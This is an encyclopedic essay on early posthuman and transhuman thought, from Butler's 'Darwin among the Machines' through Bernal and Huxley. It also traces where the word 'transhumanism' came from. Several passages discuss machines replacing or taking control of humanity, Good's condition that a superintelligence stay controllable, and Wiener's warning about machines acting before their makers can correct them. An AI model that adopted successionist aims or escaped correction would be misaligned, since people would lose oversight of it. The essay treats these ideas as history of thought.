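# Posthuman and transhuman ideas in early philosophy of artificial intelligence

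## What the words mean, and the main dates

Posthuman and transhuman ideas concern what might come after human beings as they now are. In the early philosophy of artificial intelligence, they took two main forms. Some writers expected machines to surpass and replace people, while others expected people to rebuild themselves until they were more like machines than like their ancestors. The English writer Samuel Butler described the first idea in a newspaper letter in 1863, about ninety years before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. By 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec published *Mind Children*, engineers were discussing both ideas as practical forecasts. Scholars in the humanities had meanwhile begun to question whether people in the discussion had a clear idea of what they meant by "human".

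### The terms

Most of these writers either extend humanism or argue against it. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) traces humanism's roots to Greece, Rome and the Renaissance, and dates it as a named tradition to the early nineteenth century. Its central tenets are that human beings, unlike the rest of nature, have reason and self-awareness; that they are free to make their own laws and shape their surroundings; and that they have no fixed destiny, so they alone are responsible for their future. Critics object that this supposedly universal "human" in practice left out women and colonised peoples, and that separating humanity from nature encouraged people to exploit nature without limit.

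A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, or was made by them, but is not human in body or abilities. This includes both heavily altered descendants and robots with no human ancestry. The noun seems to come from science fiction. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from a 1954 magazine story by D. F. Galouye. "Transhuman" is a looser word. The futurist FM-2030, born F. M. Esfandiary, used it for a "transitional human", someone whose habits and use of technology already point towards posthumanity. His signs included prostheses, in vitro fertilisation and frequent travel around the world. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) notes that nobody explained why a nose job and frequent air travel would bring a person closer to being posthuman.

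Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed the limits of human biology. Someone who expects posthumans to arrive can still reject this view, because it is about what people ought to do. Transhumanists disagree about how far to go. Some are satisfied with drugs and gene editing, while others hope for uploading, which means copying a brain's organisation into a computer so that the mind runs there.

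Transhumanists disagree about whether transhumanism continues humanism or abandons it. Bostrom traces its roots to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment. Robert Ettinger, the American physics teacher who launched the movement to freeze the dead for later revival, wrote in 1989 of a break in history, with mortality and humanity on one side and immortality and transhumanity on the other. Farman finds both claims throughout the movement's writings, and they conflict over the place of human beings. If the aim is to serve human beings, their interests limit the project, but if the aim is the growth of intelligence in the universe, humanity may be a stage of that growth that ends.

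Critical posthumanism is the school in the humanities that questions the idea of a fixed, autonomous human subject. Critical posthumanists generally use "posthuman" for a way of understanding people now, while transhumanists use it for a kind of being that may exist later. Many critical posthumanists regard transhumanism as the old humanism with more advanced technology, though readers often take the two groups for allies because they share the word.

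Superintelligence means an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. The British statistician I. J. Good described the same idea in 1965 when he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Neither definition requires the machine to be conscious or to care about anyone.

Succession is the replacement of humanity by machines as the leading form of intelligence. It need not mean extinction, since people could live on in a minor role. A successionist thinks succession would be good or that people should accept it, so merely predicting it does not make someone a successionist.

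### One operation, three descriptions

Suppose surgeons replace the nerve cells in a woman's brain, one at a time, with electronic parts. Each part receives the signals the old cell received and sends the signals it would have sent. She stays awake, chats with the staff and notices no change. At the end, no living cell remains in her skull, but she still remembers her childhood, and engineers can make her think a hundred times faster.

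A transhumanist would describe this as something done for her, because she chose it, escaped the decay of her brain cells, and gained abilities that no human being had before. This description assumes that the person who wakes up on the last day is the person who signed the form, which not all transhumanists accept. In the related case of uploading, Bostrom reports that transhumanists disagree about whether the copy would be conscious and whether the original person would have survived.

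Her survival matters less to a successionist, who sees her as one route by which intelligence moves from a slow, fragile medium to a fast, durable one. If an engineer announced halfway through the operation that a machine designed from scratch would outthink the finished patient, the transhumanist surgeon would carry on, because the point was to help her, but the successionist would have a reason to build the other machine.

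A critical posthumanist would object to the opening sentence, which assumes that a person is something inside a skull and that "she" stays the same while surgeons exchange its parts. In this school's view, she was always partly a product of her body, her tools, her language and the people around her, and the surgeons have already changed what she is by treating her as a pattern of signals. Critical posthumanists also raise political questions. One, posed on the website Critical Posthumanism, is whose version of "enhancement" transhumanists would enact, and in whose interest. Here, that means asking who paid for the clinic, who decided that thinking faster is an improvement, and what happens to people who refuse.

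All three observers could agree on every physical detail of the operation. The transhumanist and the successionist also agree that what is valuable in a person might continue without the body, but they disagree about whether what continues has to be the same person. The critical posthumanist doubts that a person has anything valuable that can be separated from the body.

### Where "transhumanism" comes from

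The word "transhumanism" became widely known through Julian Huxley (1887–1975), the British evolutionary biologist who was the first director-general of UNESCO. Huxley's *Transhumanism*, the opening essay of his 1957 collection *New Bottles for New Wine*, proposes it as the name for a new belief, "man remaining man, but transcending himself". The lexicographer Sheidlower (2026), in *transhumanism*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, says that the Oxford English Dictionary also dates the word to 1957.

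Even Huxley was using the word six years before that. The historian Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, found a handwritten note of 11 February 1951 in which Huxley tries it out: "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" He had been calling his outlook "scientific humanism" and then "evolutionary humanism", but neither satisfied him. "Trans-", he wrote, implies transformation and directs attention to the future more than to the biological past. He used the word in public that April, in a Washington lecture that the journal *Psychiatry* printed the same year.

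Many writers give an earlier date, 1927, and cite Huxley's book *Religion Without Revelation*. Bostrom did so in the original version of his history, although the passage he quoted comes from the 1957 essay; the 2011 reprint names the right book. The mistake probably arose because Huxley published a revised edition of *Religion Without Revelation* in 1957, and later authors dated its new material to 1927.

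Other people used the word "transhumanism" before Huxley. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, found it in a lecture that the French engineer Jean Coutrot gave on 28 May 1939 at Pontigny in Burgundy. An Algiers newspaper had printed the programme, which included a "Précis de Transhumanisme", on 17 May. Dunér puts Coutrot's first use in 1937, but Dard and Moatti's evidence goes back only to May 1939. Coutrot sometimes used the word for a gathering of different psychological types around a common truth, and sometimes for the sum of the various humanisms. He also argued that humans have changed, can change and will therefore change again, which Dard and Moatti consider close to Huxley's idea. Dunér disagrees, arguing that Coutrot had no theory of how human nature evolves.

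Coutrot was a friend of Julian Huxley's brother, the novelist Aldous, so the word may have passed through Aldous from Coutrot to Julian, or equally from Julian to Coutrot. Dard and Moatti doubt that anyone will be able to decide which. In 1940 the Canadian author W. D. Lighthall wrote of a "transhumanism" in Saint Paul, meaning a human being's passage beyond the human condition towards God. Two scholars have suggested that Julian read Lighthall, but Dunér points out that they offer no precise evidence and that no correspondence between the two men exists. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who became friendly with Julian in the late 1940s, had been using the adjective "trans-humain" since the late 1930s.

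Related words are much older. In the early fourteenth century Dante coined the Italian verb *trasumanar*, for passing beyond the human on the way to heaven, and his translator Henry Francis Cary used "transhuman" in English in 1814. *Transhuman and Transhumanism*, by the artist Vita-More, traces these words from Dante to T. S. Eliot, in whose play *The Cocktail Party* (1949) a character describes how the human is "transhumanised" through suffering. In a note of 1951, Huxley names that play as his prompt. This is the only first-hand evidence of where he got the word, though he may well have met it elsewhere and forgotten.

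The word did not pass directly from Huxley to the modern movement either. Ettinger wrote about "transhumanity" in 1972 and, as Farman notes, did not mention Julian Huxley, although he discussed Aldous for several pages. The philosopher Max More, who gave transhumanism its current definition in a 1990 essay, says he arrived at the modern sense independently. His wife, Vita-More, has called the supposed connection with Huxley a misconception. Dunér argues that Huxley nonetheless helped shape the thinking that later transhumanists share. Her argument is about the ideas, so it could hold even if several people coined the word independently.

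### Four answers to one question

The writers in this history gave four answers about what would happen to human beings if machines surpassed them, and several writers gave more than one.

The oldest idea is that machines will replace people. Butler described machines as a new kind of life that would be to humanity what humanity is to the animals. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Moravec expected something similar and was cheerful about it because he thought of the robots as humanity's children.

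Another answer is that people merge with the machines. The physicist J. D. Bernal imagined in 1929 that they would exchange most of the body for mechanical parts, and Moravec, who also expected replacement, thought that individuals could join the robots by uploading. Whether merging differs from replacement depends on personal identity. It does if the woman in the clinic survives her operation, but if she dies somewhere along the way without anyone noticing, then merging also replaces people, only more slowly.

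The third possibility is that people keep control. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had warned in 1960 that a machine might act on the purpose its makers gave it before they could correct a mistake in that purpose. Both men treated control as something people still had to secure. The question is whether a less intelligent party can keep directing a more intelligent one, and for how long.

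Critical posthumanists answer that the question of whether people or machines will win is badly put, because it treats the two as separate competitors. Human lives have long depended on tools, they argue, and the word "people" has often meant only some people. But this objection alone does not settle whether there will be human bodies in three hundred years, which someone who accepts it may still want to know.

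The first three answers are forecasts, which do not establish whether the outcome would be welcome. Readers disagreed about whether Butler was warning them or joking, but Moravec's readers had no such doubt.

### The usual history, and who wrote it

Accounts of this lineage very often rely on a 2005 article by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, who was himself a participant. He had founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce in 1998 and had produced its statement of common positions, the *Transhumanist FAQ*. He mentions both in the article, writing about himself in the third person. He also lists himself with Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil among those who had given reasons for taking seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive before 2050.

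This makes the article a good source on the movement of the 1990s, but it needs more care as a guide to earlier periods. It starts with the epic of Gilgamesh and moves through the Renaissance and Francis Bacon, presenting transhumanism as the latest form of a very old human wish. Dunér notes that such long pedigrees are common in histories by transhumanists, and cites the sociologist James Michael MacFarlane, who considers them strategic. The article's omissions matter as much for the present subject. Bostrom's section on thinking machines goes from the golem of Jewish legend to Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.*, and then to Turing, Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge, without mentioning Butler or Wiener. Bostrom quotes Good's sentence about the last invention but leaves out the condition that the machine be docile.

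The website Critical Posthumanism is slanted the other way, since it is openly hostile to the movement it describes. Bostrom writes that the Californian transhumanists' magazine *Extropy* first appeared in 1988, the date used here, while the website gives 1989.

### Main dates

- 1863: Samuel Butler, "Darwin among the Machines", a newspaper letter on machines as humanity's heirs.
- 1929: J. D. Bernal, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, on life in space and mechanical bodies.
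- 1951: Alan Turing, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk on machines that learn and then outstrip their makers.
- 1957: Julian Huxley, "Transhumanism", the essay that made the word public.
- 1960: Norbert Wiener, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a warning about machines with the wrong purpose.
- 1965: I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", on machines that design better machines.
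- 1977: Ihab Hassan, "Prometheus as Performer", an early essay on a posthumanist culture.
- 1985: Donna Haraway, "A Manifesto for Cyborgs", on the cyborg as a figure for feminist politics.
- 1988: Hans Moravec, *Mind Children*, on robots as descendants and on moving minds into machines.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity", a forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years.
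- 1999: N. Katherine Hayles, *How We Became Posthuman*, on how scientists came to treat information as separable from bodies.
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, on how such an intellect might arise and why controlling it would be hard.

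## Machines as humanity's evolutionary heirs: Samuel Butler and his readers

Samuel Butler (1835–1902) was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he first wrote about machines taking over the world. He had meant to become a clergyman but found that he could not do so in good conscience, and he left England in 1859, at about the time Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler read the book soon afterwards, and in December 1862 he explained it in a dialogue for *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper (collected in *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914). One speaker says that plants and animals multiply until they compete for what they need. Their offspring differ slightly from them and pass some of those differences on, so helpful differences accumulate over millions of years. Darwin, who did not know the author, sent the dialogue to a magazine editor and praised it for giving "so clear and accurate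 a view" of his theory. Butler therefore understood the theory well when he applied it to machines six months later.

### The letter of 1863

Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in *The Press* on 13 June 1863 under the name "Cellarius". He begins by tracing all machinery back to the lever and contrasting its rapid progress, up to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, with the slow development of plants and animals. He proposes that machines form a new "mechanical kingdom" beside the mineral, vegetable and animal ones, and that people have so far seen only its crudest forms.

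Butler supports the idea with a mock natural history in which watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. He calls the useless knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe a rudimentary organ, the remains of a broad foot that once kept the hot bowl off the table.

Engineers keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", and Butler expects this power to do for them what intellect has done for human beings. Meanwhile, people feed, repair and build the machines, and every day more workers spend their lives on these tasks. Butler concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicts that they will surpass people in character as well as in strength, because they will feel no jealousy, greed or guilt.

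Butler gives this story two endings. In the first, people become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and live more comfortably than before. Butler expects the machines to be kind because they depend on human beings for fuel, repairs and reproduction. He adds that people treat their livestock kindly too, and that eating animals has done more for the animals' happiness than against it. In the second ending, he calls for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. He answers anyone who objects that this is impossible by saying that humanity's servitude has then already begun.

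Butler's comfortable ending holds only while machines need people. He admits that machines may eventually reproduce without help, and that people will work toward this because they expect to gain from it. His claim that people already serve the machines is weaker. A stoker who shovels coal into an engine is working for the engine's owner, who wants cloth or transport and will scrap the engine when a better one is available.

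### Machines as limbs

By 1865 Butler was back in London, studying art, and he sent *The Press* an essay that contradicted his earlier letter. "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night-thoughts"), which he blamed on a late glass of whisky, appeared on 29 July. In it he says that "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself, was mistaken to treat machines as creatures and expect them to triumph. He now argues that machines are extra limbs. An ape that picked up a stick had lengthened its arm, a man who writes in a pocket-book keeps part of his memory there, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

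On this view, human beings continue to evolve, but as a unit with their tools. Inventions also shape the people who grow up among them, so Butler calls his contemporaries "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". He jokes that a rich man is a more highly organised animal than a poor man, because only the rich man can attach a steamship to himself. He also describes the life of peoples with few tools as "scarcely human at all", the kind of narrow use of "human" that critics of humanism object to.

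Butler returned to his first theory and developed it after arguing against it in "Lucubratio Ebria". On 1 July 1865 the *Reasoner*, a London paper, printed "The Mechanical Creation", his enlarged version of the 1863 letter. "Lucubratio Ebria" came out later, but he wrote it first, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines.

### The Book of the Machines

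Butler brought both theories together in *Erewhon or, Over the Range*, a novel he published anonymously in 1872. It describes a traveller's stay in a country that has banned most machinery. About five hundred years before his visit, a treatise called "The Book of the Machines" had persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy most of their machines, in a struggle said to have killed half the population. Three chapters consist mainly of the traveller's translation of the treatise.

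The treatise starts with consciousness. Anyone who had seen the earth as a hot, lifeless ball would have thought consciousness impossible there, yet it developed. Either simple things such as plants already have a trace of it, in which case engines may too, or conscious beings descend from things that had none, in which case conscious machines may descend from today's unconscious ones. The treatise expresses fear of the speed at which machines are changing, not of any existing machine.

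He then takes up the objection that machines serve their owners. On this view, an engine is only a more economical horse, and people discard it when it stops being useful. He answers that owners must replace it with a better one, because whoever neglects new machinery "is left behind in the race of competition". He argues that machines cannot struggle with one another as animals do, so they have "got man to do their struggling for them". The owner is therefore less free than he looks, and so is the engine driver, who obeys his employers because they supply him with food and warmth, just as he supplies the engine with coal and water.

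The writer also answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. He grants that nobody will see two steam engines with their young playing at the door of the shed, but he thinks most machines already come from other machines. They need people's help, but red clover needs the humble-bee to set seed, and no one concludes that clover has no reproductive system. A critic might object that the machine that makes a thimble is not itself a thimble. He replies that a butterfly's egg produces a caterpillar, and that most ants and bees leave breeding to a few members of the colony. He also describes a complicated machine as "a city or society" rather than a single thing, with special breeders for each part and other machines and workers to put the parts together.

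The remedy has changed since 1863. The writer calculates that humanity would die out within six weeks if people lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more, so he asks only for the destruction of whatever people can do without. He attributes the argument for comfortable domestication, which Butler had made in his own voice in the letter, to people who "acquiesce in so dishonourable a future". His only answer to them is that the thought of other beings superseding his race horrifies him as much as the thought that his remote ancestors were not human.

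Butler must have intended the irony in that sentence. After arguing from evolution for three chapters, the writer rests his case on a feeling that is inconsistent with accepting evolution. A reader who believes that humans descended from animals needs some other reason to object to mechanical descendants, and the treatise does not give one.

A rival Erewhonian answers with the theory of "Lucubratio Ebria", that man is a "machinate mammal" and machines are his detached limbs. The one danger he sees is that machines may protect the weak so well that the human body degenerates until only "soul and mechanism" remain. He loses the debate, and the country outlaws all inventions of the previous 271 years.

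### How far Butler was joking

Some reviewers thought Butler was ridiculing Darwin, and he wrote to Darwin to deny it. In his letter of 11 May 1872, Butler called the idea that machines will supplant humanity an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first developed "for mere fun" and "without a particle of serious meaning". In *Erewhon* he had wanted to show how easily an ingenious writer can defend an absurd proposition. His hidden target was Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century theologian whose *Analogy of Religion* (1736) compared God's government in scripture with the order of nature to argue that both had the same author.

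Butler was writing to a man he admired and was afraid he had offended, so he had a motive to play down the chapters. But he said much the same in public a month later, in the preface to the second edition, where he again denied laughing at Darwin and hinted that he had a different book in mind as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

In the preface to the 1901 edition of *Erewhon*, Butler recalls that the theory of machines as limbs led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit* (1877), which he still believed "quite sound". Later writers remembered him for the rival idea, which he had disowned.

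Historians sometimes attribute the arguments in *Erewhon* to Butler himself rather than to his characters. *Babbage Meets Darwin* does so on the ground that they grew out of his earlier articles. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of the whole tradition, credits him both with the fear that machines prey on people and with the fear that they will weaken the human body, but Butler gave those fears to two Erewhonians on opposite sides of the debate. The novelist E. M. Forster, who admired Butler's method, called him "a master of the oblique".

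Butler's disbelief does not refute the argument. But if he built it to show how analogy misleads, it should have a fault somewhere.

### Variation, inheritance and selection

Darwin's process needs variation, inheritance and selection. His American colleague Asa Gray had already looked for all three in boats, in an article of July 1860. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes the article as perhaps the first published comparison of its kind. An owner who fits a new rudder supplies the variation. Inheritance is hypothetical, since boats do not reproduce, but "if boats could engender", Gray writes, they would pass the new rudder on. People choose the best boats for each use, and the others die out.

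Variation works differently in machines and living things. In Butler's dialogue, changes of food, climate or circumstance make offspring differ slightly, and many of the differences fail. An engineer usually changes a machine because he expects the change to cure a fault, and he can reject a bad design before anyone builds it. This foresight helps to explain why machines improve so much faster than animals, which was Butler's starting point. But if the speed comes from human designers, it gives no reason to expect the same pace without them, unless machines can take over the designing.

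The parallel is weakest on inheritance. A steam engine contains no instructions for making another. People keep those instructions in drawings, tools and trained hands, and they can copy a part from one machine into an unrelated one. Butler's example of clover, which needs bees to reproduce, does not remove the difficulty, because the bee only carries pollen and the plan of the next plant is in the seed. His "city" is a better answer, because mines, foundries and workshops together do rebuild all their own parts. However, that city includes the engineers, so it reproduces as a society of people and machines, which looks more like the human being with extra limbs than like a rival species.

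Butler said from the start that among machines, "subservience to the use of man" took the place of natural selection. In 1910 an American Theosophical newsletter objected that this ruins the analogy, because people choose machines consciously. Yet farmers also choose consciously which sheep to breed, and flocks still change over the generations. The problem is Butler's expectation that machines will become masters. Farmers who breed sheep for human use get more wool and mutton without the sheep gaining power over them. Similarly, the fact that people keep only the machines that suit them is not by itself a reason to expect machines to become masters.

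Butler's best answer concerns competition. A manufacturer who would prefer fewer machines must still buy them if his rivals do, and his rivals are in the same position. Together their purchases create a world that cannot do without machinery, though each manufacturer chose only his next machine. The argument requires only rivalry between people and a dependence that becomes hard to reverse, so it does not rely on Butler's biology. It makes a good case that people will come to depend on machines, but to show that machines will succeed humanity, Butler would also have to show that they could maintain, copy and improve themselves without human help.

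### Marshall, Eliot and the magazine writers

Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, imagined a machine that could learn in about 1867. As a young fellow of a Cambridge college, he described it in "Ye Machine", a paper for a small discussion club. He wanted to know how much of the mind a mechanism could account for. *Babbage Meets Darwin* explains that the machine has a brain of wheels. When two wheels turn together, the machine connects them with a loose band, which it tightens each time they turn together again, until turning one wheel turns the other. The machine thus learns to associate things that occur together. A second set of wheels lets it predict what will follow from what.

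Marshall then supposes that the machine "might make others like itself". Accidents would make the copies differ slightly, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and keep running longest. Marshall says natural selection "would thus be in full operation". The survival of a design would depend on its machines' access to fuel rather than on customers. He thought a powerful enough machine might dig its own coal and discover laws of nature unknown to people.

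He repaired Butler's analogy by assuming that a machine of wheels and bands could build another, but he did not explain how, which was the difficult part. He seems to have come to the subject through psychology, Herbert Spencer's writings on evolution, and Charles Babbage's calculating engines. Few people heard the paper, and it was not in print until 1994, so it can have had little influence on later writers about machines.

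The novelist George Eliot reached a larger public in 1879 with "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. The narrator argues with a cheerful friend named Trost about machines that might come to feed, repair and reproduce themselves. The narrator imagines these machines putting labourers out of work first and the most intellectual people later, while human bodies grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous". Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the narrator's reason for thinking this possible, which is that every new combination of parts has effects its inventor did not foresee. Some of the variation in machines would then be accidental, which partly answers the objection about designers.

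Eliot's machines also differ from Butler's in lacking consciousness. The Erewhonian writer expected mechanical life to become conscious, or something more than conscious. Eliot's narrator imagines a planet of machines that perform all the functions of language with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Humanity's heirs would then take over its work with nobody there to benefit. Small finds the chapter prescient less about the machines themselves than about how people would argue over them.

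Butler believed Eliot had "cribbed" from *Erewhon*. She may have been alluding to it, but she knew Darwin and Spencer personally and could have come up with the idea on her own. Her narrator says such thoughts are flying about in the air with other germs and that nobody really holds them.

Butler certainly influenced some twentieth-century writers, including Forster, who acknowledged the debt. In Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in the care of a worldwide Machine, and their society collapses when the apparatus that repairs it breaks down. Turing also mentioned Butler in his 1951 talk. For most of the other stories in Taylor and Dorin's survey, the only evidence of Butler's influence is that the themes are similar.

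In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), factory-made workers, for whom Čapek introduced the word "robot", rebel and surround the last people in the factory. The robots cannot make more of their kind without a secret written formula, which is the only thing the people have left to bargain with. Taylor and Dorin find that Čapek is the only writer in their survey who considers at any length whether people might keep control of machines by controlling how they reproduce.

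The American magazines dropped that restriction. In "Automata", published in *Weird Tales* in 1929, the British writer S. Fowler Wright describes machines that no longer need people to service them and that design their own offspring. He presents their takeover as both the next stage of evolution and a warning. He writes that people of the early twentieth century stood "in silent adoration" around machines that made newspapers or needles, and could no more imagine what would follow than an ape pulling branches together for shelter could imagine a cathedral.

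John W. Campbell, an American who was later an influential science-fiction editor, made the same outcome consoling. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and intelligent machines live in peace until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a better machine to fight them, which leads to a better one still, and the last in the series drives the invaders off. By then no humans are left. Shortly before the end, one of the last two comforts the other: "The children of men still live—the machines will go on." He says the machines will have a better flesh, free of sickness and decay, that advances overnight instead of over thousands of years.

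Butler had described machines as successors and a rival race, whereas Campbell's dying man speaks as their parent, as Moravec later would. Campbell made this comforting view easier to accept by having invaders kill the humans, so that the machines inherit the earth without having taken it from anyone.

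## Humans remaking themselves: Bernal, Huxley and the Extropians

Campbell's last humans took comfort in the machines that would outlive them. Other writers of the period thought people could gain the machines' advantages if they were willing to change their own bodies and minds. The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane opened this discussion in February 1923 with a talk to the Heretics, a Cambridge society. Near the beginning of *Daedalus, or Science and the Future*, Haldane (1923) asks whether Butler was right that people would become parasites of machinery and finally lose the planet to it. He then writes mostly about biology, which he thought had replaced physics as the centre of scientific interest.

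Haldane's forecast is an imaginary essay by an undergraduate 150 years in the future. In it, scientists produce the first child grown outside the womb in 1951, a process he calls ectogenesis. By the student's own time, fewer than three in ten British children are "born of woman". Only a small, chosen part of the population become parents, so each generation writes better music and commits fewer thefts than the one before. The student believes that this selection saved civilisation from the "greater fertility of the less desirable" classes. Haldane thought that changing living people, perhaps through their glands, might achieve as much, but that biologists knew too little to say how. The published talk became a bestseller, and Bostrom credits it with starting a chain of books about the future, including Bernal's.

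### Bernal's brain in a cylinder

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, J. D. Bernal (1929), a Cambridge physicist in his late twenties, considers three enemies of the rational soul: the physical world, the body, and the mind's own fears and confusions. He thinks that changing the body by altering heredity, as Haldane wanted, would be slow and could never go beyond "the possibilities of flesh and blood". He instead proposes surgery on the living person, a method Haldane had passed over.

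Like Butler in "Lucubratio Ebria", Bernal starts with an ape-ancestor who picks up a stone and so adds a foreign object to its body. Clothes and spectacles are later additions. Butler's extra limbs stay separate from the body, but for Bernal the "decisive step" comes when surgeons put the foreign object inside living tissue. He argues that this would be more efficient, because a civilised worker lives mainly by his mind, while his limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in his food and need exercise to stay healthy. Bernal calls them "mere parasites". This assumes that the body exists to keep the mind working. Someone who enjoys swimming or dancing has another use for limbs, and Bernal makes room for such people by giving everyone a long youth in an ordinary body.

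Bernal asks readers to treat the details as a fable. In it, an eminent physiologist sooner or later breaks his neck or finds that his body has worn out, and must give up either his body or his life. Experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive by supplying it with blood, and he thought this was three-quarters of the way to doing the same for a man. A brain cut off from the world would be as good as dead, so surgeons would connect its nerves to instruments that exchange electrical signals with them.

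The transformation begins as a rescue but then becomes the normal second half of life. A person starts in one of Haldane's ectogenetic factories and spends between 60 and 120 years in a "larval" stage, free for poetry, dancing and love. In the chrysalis stage that follows, surgeons rebuild the existing organs and graft on new ones, and the patient slowly learns to use them. The adult that emerges is a brain in charge of machinery, with spare nerve connections for any sense or tool it may need later. Transformed people soon take over the medical profession that carries out the operations.

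Bernal describes the body at this stage as a short, rigid cylinder, probably made of some new fibrous material. The brain sits inside it in warm circulating fluid, and an artificial heart, lung and digestive system supplies it with blood. The eyes look into an optical box that can switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. Limbs like a crab's range from tiny manipulators to powerful levers, and some of them repair the others. Many sense organs and tools are far away and belong to whoever is using them, so the brain seldom has to travel. Bernal estimates that such a person would live 300 years, or perhaps 1,000, before the brain cells die.

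Bernal proposes two ways round that limit. A surgeon who can connect a nerve to a machine can also connect it to another person's brain, by wire or radio. Bernal expects people to share thoughts for particular tasks at first, and eventually to leave the connections open, until several brains function as one organism. When an old brain in the group dies, its memories have already passed into a shared store and a younger brain takes its place, so the compound mind need never die. The minds would form a hierarchy, with some members looking after the rest and others specialising in sensing.

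Bernal says each member would keep some individuality, because the cells in a brain are more densely connected to one another than to cells in neighbouring brains. At least one early reviewer was unconvinced. *The Man of the Future*, a notice in a New Zealand newspaper, said the book was about man after science has "at last abolished his separate individuality". In a later chapter, Bernal himself says the ego would be "impaired for the first time". He cannot tell whether the groups would keep joining until only one intelligence remained, or stay separate and come into conflict.

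Bernal's other way to avoid death is to replace the brain. Manufactured living material gradually takes over memory and reflexes, and then synthetic parts replace the original cells. The woman in the clinic, whose surgeons exchange her nerve cells one at a time, is having an operation that Bernal described in 1929. He is confident that it "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". Eventually the human inheritance disappears, and a new life that keeps "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old" continues its development. He thinks the change might be too gradual for anyone to notice.

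Bernal gives no argument for "all of the spirit", and other parts of the book give reasons to doubt it. He expects sexual instincts to change beyond recognition, with part of their energy going into research and more of it into art. He expects people to switch feelings on deliberately to suit the task. He predicts that surgeons will alter the body before anyone understands the effect on the mind, which might make it far more capable or "wreck the whole organism". He also says the psychology of a completely mechanised being must remain a mystery, in which case he cannot know that its spirit would be ours.

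In the future Bernal imagined, the intelligence is always a human brain or something that has grown out of one, and no machine thinks for itself. Even artificial life is to serve people and is "not allowed to evolve freely except for experimental purposes". In a 1968 foreword, Bernal listed the electronic computer among the triumphs of physics for its use in guidance and communications, but ranked it well below the discovery of the structure of DNA.

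This matters for an objection Bernal raises against himself, that people with ordinary bodies could get the same powers from well-designed external machines. He replies that a surgically altered man might at first be less capable than a healthy one, though still better off than a dead one. Once machinery has improved enough, the ordinary brain and body will become the limiting factor, and the altered man will be more capable. This reply works if human brains must do the thinking, but Bernal does not consider that the external machines might come to think too, and might surpass both men.

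### Altered and unaltered humanity

Bernal admits that he felt distaste while imagining these bodies, and he expects most people to react much more strongly. This could divide the human race, with one section perfecting ordinary human life while the other "gropes" beyond it.

In his last chapter, Bernal expects scientists, technicians and those who think like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, to remake their bodies. He expects most people to stay as they are, just as more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. Past aristocracies never separated permanently from everyone else because their differences were superficial and others could copy them, but he thinks rebuilt bodies would be hard to copy. The rest of humanity, with peace and plenty, would leave the running of the world to experts. Psychologists could keep them in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom",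 and they would notice that something terrifying had happened only when it was too late to prevent it.

Bernal also gives reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. Research needs more and more routine workers and has to recruit talent from the whole population, so scientists cannot become a closed caste. They are also emotionally conservative and would be more shocked than anyone at the idea of abandoning the rest of mankind. But he thinks their ties to everyone else will weaken as scientific institutions grow rich and independent, which he considers more likely in a future Soviet state than under capitalism. He gives the whole scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance.

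If both kinds of people stayed on one planet, the altered ones might have to reduce the numbers of the others "in self-defense". Bernal prefers that the altered people leave for space and keep the earth as "a human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants do not know they are being observed. He says this should please both sides. For the other nine-tenths of humanity, though, the outcome is very close to the one Butler described in 1863, in which people live comfortably under kind masters, even though Bernal's masters would have human ancestors.

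### Huxley and the direction of evolution

Julian Huxley wanted all of humanity to transcend itself, not only an exceptional individual here and there. He wrote in his 1957 essay on transhumanism that the human species can do this "in its entirety, as humanity". Philosophy Now's *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism* explains that in Huxley's evolutionary humanism, human nature has no fixed form because our species is still evolving.

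Huxley argues that evolution has produced a species that understands evolution. Humans already decide which other species survive and what kind of world their descendants will live in, so they are directing evolution whether or not they intend to, like a man made managing director of a huge business without having applied. Since they cannot give up this role, he argues, they should try to do it well. Huxley thinks that even fortunate people live far below their capacities, and he wants systematic study of what human beings could become, and social conditions that would let more of them become it. The essay does not discuss computers.

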